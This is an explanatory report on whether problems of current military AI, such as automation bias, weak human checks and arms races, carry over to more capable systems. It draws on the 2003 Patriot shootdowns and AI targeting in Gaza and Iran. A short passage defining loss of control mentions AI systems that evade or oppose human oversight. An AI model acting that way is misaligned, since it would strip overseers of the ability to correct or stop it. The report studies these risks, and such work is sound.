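# Problems that today's military AI shares with more capable future systems

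## What carries over from near-term to long-term military AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once required trained people, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images, steering a missile through its last seconds of flight, suggesting targets and drafting staff papers. One debate about it concerns systems in use or close to it, and focuses on mistaken strikes, civilian deaths and the laws of war. Another concerns whether people could still direct systems far more capable than any an army now has. The terms "human control", "unpredictability" and "arms race" appear in both debates. Sometimes the near-term problem is an early form of the long-term one, but the same term can also refer to two different problems. Studying a fault that better engineering will fix in five years gives planners little help in preparing for later systems.

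### Basic terms

The US Defense Department defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and concludes that such weapons have existed for decades. One of its examples is the American Shrike, a missile that homes on enemy radar. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". The two statements are consistent only if they refer to different weapons, presumably a missile that seeks one kind of signal in the first case and a weapon that searches for and identifies its own targets in the second.

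Armed forces use the term *human in the loop* when a person must approve each action, and *human on the loop* when the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Approval can come early. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) classes "fire and forget" missiles as human in the loop because a person picks the target before launch, even though that person has no further part in the attack. Both terms describe when a person can act, but not how much they know or how long they have to think. Two policy standards try to address this. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not oblige anyone to approve each engagement. Campaigners and many states want the stronger standard of *meaningful human control*, under which a person has enough information, time and authority to make a real choice.

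A *decision-support system* analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides. Grand-Clément (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, identified 18 kinds of military task that come before anyone selects or strikes a target, and described AI capabilities for each. The tasks span command, information management, logistics and training. She expected governments to find AI less controversial in these tasks than in weapons, partly because it is less visible, although the results feed into later strikes. Keeping an officer in the loop doesn't ensure that recommendations are properly checked, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

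An *AI agent* is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions along the way. Agents make blame harder to assign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, notes that when several agents interact, people may struggle to establish when and how a failure occurred. *Escalation* is a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict, whether or not anyone intended it.

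*Loss of control* means that people can no longer predict, correct or stop what an AI system does, though some published definitions are stricter than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It also adopts a distinction from an earlier edition of that report between passive loss, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing so, and active loss, in which systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight.

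Passive loss of control can happen without a scheming AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates this with a war example in which governments bring AI systems into decisions about fighting, possibly because of threats that the sellers of those systems exaggerated.

### Four scales behind two labels

Near-term concerns arise from systems in use or close to it. Long-term concerns arise from much more capable systems or from effects that last very long, and these two criteria can pick out different concerns. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) reviewed how researchers had used the two labels and found that they mixed four scales: capabilities (how advanced the AI system is), impacts (how far into the future its effects reach), certainty (how well understood or speculative the issue is), and extremity (how large the harm could be). The paper's literature survey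 puts autonomous weapons among the usual near-term examples, and race dynamics and international security among the long-term ones, so a race to build autonomous weapons fits both labels.

The Shrike, which follows one kind of signal, is near the bottom of the capabilities scale. Centaur, software from the German firm Helsing, is well above it. According to Wood and colleagues, Centaur took full control of a Gripen fighter in an air combat test against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. But Centaur only flies and fights, which is far from the general ability that long-term concerns usually assume.

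Even a modest AI system can have effects that take years to appear. Grand-Clément lists the loss of skills among military personnel as one of the downsides of handing tasks to AI. An army that lets software do its planning saves staff time right away, but it may not notice that it has lost the skill of planning until the officers who learned to plan without the software have retired.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examined how civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states add to the danger from advanced AI, and were more confident about some effects than others. They judged that such wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, since fighting tests new capabilities and spreads them, and pointed to arms-race dynamics already under way. They also asked whether these wars make loss of control more harmful, for instance by pushing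 governments to field systems before making them safe. They called this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and did not build even a rough numerical model of it, because they thought that would give false precision.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts a 1983 incident that shows extremity most clearly. The Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to notify the leadership, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected on clouds for missiles. The incident is clearly near-term on three scales, because the machinery was crude by later standards, the danger was immediate, and the fault is now well understood. On the scale of extremity, however, what it could have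 led to ranks with the worst things anyone fears from AI.

Weapons that kill on a smaller scale can also matter for long-term risk. According to *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), it is hard to see a plausible way for autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe directly, but their spread is likely to raise the risk of one.

Researchers have talked past each other because they mixed the scales. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon, and the actual dispute was over whether the problem was worth working on now.

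*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers and military ethicists have both underestimated the danger of AI-driven cyberwarfare. It objects that safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and mostly from first principles. Military cases can supply some of the missing detail, provided they involve the same kind of loss of control.

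### Aguirre's parallels

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, made the best-known case that today's military AI shares problems with more capable future systems. In 2020 he addressed people who worried about catastrophic risk from advanced AI but who, he thought, had paid too little attention to weapons. He listed parallels between autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, and argued that treaties on the weapons would be practice for governing AGI.

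Several of the parallels between general AI and AI weapons concern the conditions under which they are developed. In both fields, a race is natural and dangerous. A country loses if it stays out, but it can also lose by competing if the competition leaves everyone less safe. Governments are likely to be involved in general AI, and militaries may be too, while both are certain to be involved in AI weapons. Secrecy is likely in both fields, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what anyone has built.

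Responsibility is another problem that today's military AI shares with more capable systems. Aguirre asked who is at fault if a weapon programmed to obey the laws of war breaks them. He also raised a harder case, in which a commander gives an illegal order. A weapon that can refuse the order might also refuse lawful ones, while a weapon that cannot refuse removes a check that human soldiers sometimes provide. Designers of general AI face the same choice between a system that always obeys and one that sometimes refuses.

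His remaining parallels are technical. People may be unable to foresee what either kind of system will do, or to intervene effectively when it goes wrong. Early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, as when a weapon hits the wrong building. Later versions are dangerous because they are competent enough to hit whatever their owner or programming selects before anyone can object.

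The racing parallel has the clearest mechanism. Fujimoto and Benz argue that a military leader who compares human operators with AI systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper will conclude that the machines should replace the people, and that declining to do so may look irresponsible. This reasoning gets stronger as the machines improve. But Kempkey and colleagues observe that armies also want reliable and predictable equipment, so the pressure to deploy unsafe systems depends on how much speed and capability armies give up by making them safe. If they give up little, commanders have less reason to skip safety. Neither paper measures this loss, and until someone measures it, the racing parallel is weaker than it sounds.

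The parallel about competence differs from the others. Here, an issue *carries over* if its cause is still present when systems become much more capable. Misidentifying a building and efficiently carrying out a bad instruction are both dangerous, but they have different causes. Aguirre argues that the danger persists while one cause replaces another. That may well be true, but it is also a reason for caution about his list, because making targeting more accurate would end the early danger and do nothing about the later one.

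### The case against generalising

Wood and colleagues would object to looking for problems that carry over from today's military AI to future systems, or at least to treating military AI as a single category when doing so. They survey its uses across the armed forces, from target recommendation and drone swarms to aircraft maintenance and office email, and consider what could go wrong with each. The risks differ so much that they recommend avoiding the term "AI" in the debate as far as possible and naming particular systems and uses instead.

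Different military uses of AI raise different concerns. A facial-recognition service of the kind Clearview AI has offered Ukraine raises worries about bias and false matches. A system that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio traffic raises few worries about bias based on appearance, but it may misread a local dialect and flag a harmless expression as suspect. Automation bias is a central concern with target-recommendation software, because it lets a person offload a decision about who might live or die. It is hardly a concern with a drone that has "last mile" autonomy, which completes its attack on its own after jamming cuts the link to its operator, because nobody is reading a recommendation. The concern with such a drone is mostly whether it will reliably hit the right target. Even two uses of language models can carry different risks. The US Defense Department's GAMECHANGER tool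 mainly retrieves policy documents, so it avoids many of the errors made by software that composes answers.

If a criticism of one system does not apply to another in service in the same year, nobody can assume that it will apply to systems that do not exist yet. The objection is right on this point, so anyone who claims that problems carry over has to show it case by case.

Some problems can still carry over, because some of their causes lie in the circumstances in which armed forces use each system, which the article sets aside for reasons of length. Wood and colleagues describe one such cause in discussing uncrewed fighters that fly under a human commander. As combat speeds up, others may begin to see the commander as a bottleneck and press for less human input. That pressure would apply to any fast system, whatever software it runs. They also concede that an intelligence tool and a targeting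 tool can make the same mistake, with only the stakes differing. The objection is stronger against claims about how a machine works inside than against claims about the people and governments around it.

### Where the cause sits

Two questions therefore apply to each military case. The first is whether the problem's cause lies in the machine, the human overseer, the organisation that fields the system, or the rivalry between states. The second is whether much greater capability would leave that cause unchanged, strengthen it or remove it. If greater capability would remove the cause, the problem does not carry over, however alarming it is today. This report's classification draws on the works discussed above, but none of them proposes it.

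Petrov's false alarm shows why one incident can give several answers to the questions. Part of the cause was that the machine misread sunlight, which better sensors and software would very probably fix. Petrov caught the error because he doubted the system. But an officer who has seen a far better system be right thousands of times has less reason to doubt it on the day it is wrong. Greater capability could therefore weaken the human check even as it made errors rarer.

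The organisation's procedure required Petrov to report the attack, and he had to disobey it. A more capable warning system would not change that procedure. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for this kind of disobedience, and suggest that if they could not, one must question whether to build them. The underlying danger came from a rivalry in which each side kept nuclear weapons ready to answer an attack. Greater capability would not remove that rivalry, and would make it worse if it shortened the time for decisions. Kempkey and colleagues count shortened decision time among the factors that recur across their routes to catastrophe.

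These answers are judgements about mechanisms, because nobody has observed a much more capable system in a war. "Greater capability" can also mean more accurate recognition, faster action or better planning, and each may affect a given cause differently. A judgement deserves more confidence where the cause has already persisted through several generations of equipment, and less where it rests on one incident or on an argument about what a future commander would do.

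## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and incoming missiles and fires missiles to destroy them. A small crew operates it from a control station. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer classified targets by criteria that engineers had programmed, so it was not AI in the sense of software that learns from data. But its crews, like the people who now oversee military AI, had to monitor a machine's classifications with very little time to check whether they were wrong.

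A Patriot battery can work in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. He thought the mode suited Safeguard, which would have fired only in a nuclear war, but not the Patriot, which works in lower and more crowded airspace. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. According to Hawley, the war left the Army with too much faith in the automatic mode.

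### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display indicating an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft is meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

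The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the RAF board of inquiry's explanation of why the computer mistook the aircraft for a missile. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had paid little attention to false alarms.

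The Tornado failed to answer the query because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second set of IFF codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery was also cut off from the wider picture of the airspace because its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board considered that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a better picture.

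The crew's one check was also weaker than it looked. The computer had classified the Tornado as hostile partly because it received no IFF reply, so when the crew relied on the missing reply, they were reusing part of the computer's evidence.

The American investigation reached a similar view of the crew's conduct. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

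Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. By then commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot launch. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but had batteries hold their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending them only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was of a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, who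 was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004), died instantly.

The second look therefore protected friendly aircraft only if the officer giving orders remembered which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew things that the officer had not known at the time. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That is about as strict as human control gets, and Hawley points out that it largely took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission.

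### Rare errors and frequent friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, nonetheless judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootdowns come to roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. But the Patriots engaged only eleven targets, counting the nine missiles and the two aircraft, and nearly one in five was friendly. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even rare mistakes make up a large share of the alarms. A crew can therefore be unwise to believe an alarm even if they know the system is almost always right.

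The board blamed poor IFF performance, which exercises had already revealed, and the lack of a shared picture among air-defence systems. It also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to this war, because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. It recommended more involvement and control by the operators. That depends on operators being able to do the job, and psychologists had doubted for 20 years whether automation leaves them able to do it.

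### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of that doubt in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants, where engineers typically automated the routine work and left abnormal conditions to a human operator. She argued that this may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Hollnagel and Dekker, in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), define an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

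Automation removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice and aware of what the plant was doing, and leaves the operator mostly watching. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over in an already abnormal situation, with skills that have had little use. This is the basis of Bainbridge's paradox that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

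Hawley found the same pattern in the Patriot. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and that long periods of correct operation make them less inclined to check. When something does go wrong, they are slow to notice it and to work out what is happening.

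Hawley adds that automation often increases the need for training, because an operator must understand how the system reaches its results to know when to overrule it. After 1991, however, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Patriots were subject to a requirement for "positive human control", similar to the Pentagon's later rules on autonomous weapons. He thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, but in his experience officials treated the requirement as met if there was a person at the console.

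Hawley was himself involved, having warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. He reports that a member of the investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The laboratory published a version of it only in 2005, after the shootdowns. Still, his account of what crews learned agrees with the findings of the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board.

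However, Bainbridge's mechanism does not fit the two shootdowns perfectly. The war was only days old when the Tornado crew died, and the inquiry did not find that a long run of correct alarms had made the Patriot crew less attentive. The Army had told the crew to trust the machine. The officer in the F/A-18 case made a different kind of mistake, because he misunderstood what his order would do. These accidents are better evidence that an organisation can train people not to supervise a machine than that supervision declines by itself.

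### Blame beyond the crew

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the shootdowns back to the way the US military buys software. Contractors typically worked through a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development and testing, and operators had little say until the end, when changing the design was expensive. Testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made the system much safer, because problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) left them so little time and information to overrule it.

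Ding's evidence includes the Army's own follow-up study, the Patriot Vigilance Project, which began as an inquiry into whether operators were alert enough. After reviewing 20 years of the Patriot's development, the researchers warned against blaming the operators too much. Hawley, who led the Army's efforts on vigilance, also criticises the one-way development process, so he and Ding differ mainly over how much a better crew could have achieved.

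CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argued more generally that common fears about AI in war either went beyond what the technology could do or overlooked that armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process for applying force. It rated the risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire from the feared scenarios as low. It was more concerned about operational risks that a military might miss if it concentrated on building a capability and neglected what people need to use it safely.

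The Tornado inquiry supports CNA's focus on the larger process around the weapon. The board named eight contributory factors, and only two, the classification criteria and the aircraft's faulty transponder, were mainly technical. The others concerned rules of engagement, crew training, communications, IFF procedures, flight routes and instructions to aircrew. But that larger process is also supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, and in 2003 it helped to cause the deaths. CNA's low estimate of risk also dates from 2018, before the rapid approval of machine-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran.

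### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cover only the cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often people accept bad advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Russia and China they sampled only city dwellers.

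Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

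People became more willing and then less willing to change an answer after AI advice as their background in AI increased, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

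Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve is therefore better evidence of how readily people rely on AI than of whether they rely on it too much. The low figure at the top of the scale is also based on few people, because three-quarters of the answers came from participants who scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn note that they tested members of the public on a single kind of military task.

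*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The study counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

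The cadets also paid more attention to how much their AI adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they heard that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets' resistance to bad advice did not make them more likely to accept good advice, since both groups rejected correct AI advice in roughly 44% to 45% of trials.

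Rejecting a system's correct output can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. Ding attributes much of the crew's confusion to information overload and awkward displays. On either account, giving operators more control would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

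The West Point result is encouraging, but it cannot show that military training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Cadets are not serving operators, and they finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, so nobody had to stay alert through a long, uneventful watch. The study also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

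The task was easier than a Patriot crew's in one respect. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had something to compare bad advice against. The Patriot crew started from a symbol that already showed the computer's classification.

Neither experiment tests Bainbridge's argument directly, because participants had no time to get used to a machine that was nearly always right. The closest evidence is in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

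### Whether a better machine solves the problem

Some causes of the 2003 deaths would disappear with better equipment. A more capable classifier could probably tell a descending Tornado from an anti-radiation missile. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which would have alerted the crew that their transponder was not working.

More capable systems would share the overseer's difficulty, although it need not lead to more deaths. If a machine gets a share *e* of its judgements wrong, and its overseer catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of judgements that are uncaught errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose that an overseer catches half of an old machine's errors. If a new machine makes half as many errors, but people trust it so completely that they catch none, as many get through as before. If it makes a hundredth as many, the number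 getting through falls fiftyfold, even though people still catch none. If the overseer had caught nine in ten of the old machine's errors, the new machine would have to make a tenth as many, with none caught, for the same number to get through.

The public inquiries give no value of *c* for Patriot crews, and an error that a crew catches causes no shootdown to investigate. A weaker human check may be an acceptable trade for fewer errors in missile defence, but it is a bad trade where a single uncaught error could start a nuclear war, as in Petrov's case, or where planners approved the system because they were counting on a person to catch its errors.

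Training can keep *c* from falling. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers the most important change to be the admission that the Patriot can be wrong. But he reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to rehearse. Hollnagel and Dekker extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, all of which can add to the problem they were meant to solve.

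Clearer displays and better identification would help too, if they give the overseer evidence the machine has not already used. The Patriot crew needed to hear from someone who knew a Tornado was returning to base. The Defense Science Board wanted air-defence systems to share and combine their data, which would have supplied that information. A much more capable system might take in every radar track, flight plan and IFF reply and present the crew with one conclusion. That conclusion would be right more often than the Patriot's was, but the crew would have no independent evidence to check it against.

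## AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crews of 2003 judged one radar track at a time and had to decide before an approaching missile arrived. Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran have since used software that helps staff pick hundreds of targets. Many of these targets are buildings or people at home, and would still be there an hour later. If the people checking the targets have too little time, it is usually because of the number of targets and the pace their commanders have chosen.

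### From surveillance data to a target

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the *kill chain*. It begins with collecting data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted calls and informants. These sources produce far more material than analysts can read, so a decision-support system first links records about the same place or person. The Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, combines more than 150 data inputs in this way, according to Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

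The software then compares the linked records with a pattern, such as the layout of a missile store or the contacts of a known militant, and produces a suggestion or a score. Someone must set a cutoff to turn the scores into a list of targets. Lowering the cutoff makes the list longer and usually less accurate.

In the planning stage that follows, Maven can rank targets and compare the fuel and munitions each attack would need, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Staff arrange strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

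Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally examine a target before a launch crew fires. Maven comes between the first intelligence inputs and these reviews. For a fixed site such as a naval base, much of the checking should happen long before a war, because Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, maintains a target list compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

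People make decisions before the software runs as well as after. An analyst classified the site, an engineer defined the pattern and an officer chose the cutoff. The person who approves the strike sees mostly what the software has assembled from those choices, and so can mistake an error in an old database for an established fact.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. His article based on their accounts, *'Lavender'*, appeared in +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, in April 2024.

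Israel's two main systems are the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. Common Dreams reports that the Gospel generates dozens of targets in a single day, and The Conversation reports 100 a day. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), and listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones.

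Abraham's sources told him that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence or check why Lavender had chosen someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". This person normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

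If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Neither figure is a count of people killed by mistake, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. But the check was weak even when an officer did it carefully, because confirming that a target was a man could catch cases where the machine had marked a woman, but not cases where it had marked a man who wasn't a fighter.

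The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has also denied using AI to identify terrorists, according to Sumability's summary of CNN's coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*.

Some of these statements are compatible with what the officers described. Any output is advisory if a person has to approve it, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. But six unnamed insiders contradict the institution they worked for on whether analysts carried out the independent examination, and Fortune could not verify their story. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but they are not public.

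If the officers are right, the main cause was the army's decision about how much checking to require. Automation bias alone does not explain that decision, because the army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong one time in ten and relaxed its checks anyway. A more accurate system would have given commanders a better argument for the same decision, so this cause would remain, and probably get stronger, as systems became more capable.

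Greater accuracy would have helped even less with a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. Abraham told Democracy Now! that these systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, led to the deaths of entire families. A better tracker would find the right man at home more reliably, but the bomb would still kill his relatives. A fairly simple tracking program was enough to produce this sort of danger, which Aguirre expected from later, more competent weapons.

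The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's paper on military AI, describes Lavender and the Gospel as systems for high-precision targeting. That may fairly describe how close a bomb lands to the chosen house, but it leaves open whether the army chose the right house or should have bombed a house at all.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

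American officials have confirmed that they used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". The military says these tools help it sift vast amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons for them. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

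However, "supported" could mean anything from an AI model finding a target that nobody knew about to staff using Maven to plan an attack on a base that had been on file for 20 years. Albergotti's sources told him that the AI was mostly there to help with unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites came from the existing list. The figure of 13,500 is good evidence that the campaign depended on the software, but not of how many targets AI proposed first.

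Commercial language models had a narrower role, as far as anyone has established. Maven uses models such as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Anthropic also supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon later had a dispute over the company's limits on the use of Claude. In March, Albergotti wrote that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions, although Palantir, which makes Maven, expected them to take on more of the planning. Even summarising affects the review, because if a summary leaves out an analyst's doubt about a site, a lawyer who reads only the summary will not know about the doubt.

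The speed did not end the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The software was built to produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and in his view it does not assess whether hitting more of them achieves anything.

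### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The published death tolls differ. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175, while Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* cited Iranian claims ranging from 168 to 180. Outsiders could do little to check these figures because Iran's authorities had shut down the internet and Human Rights Watch (2026) could not speak safely with witnesses or families.

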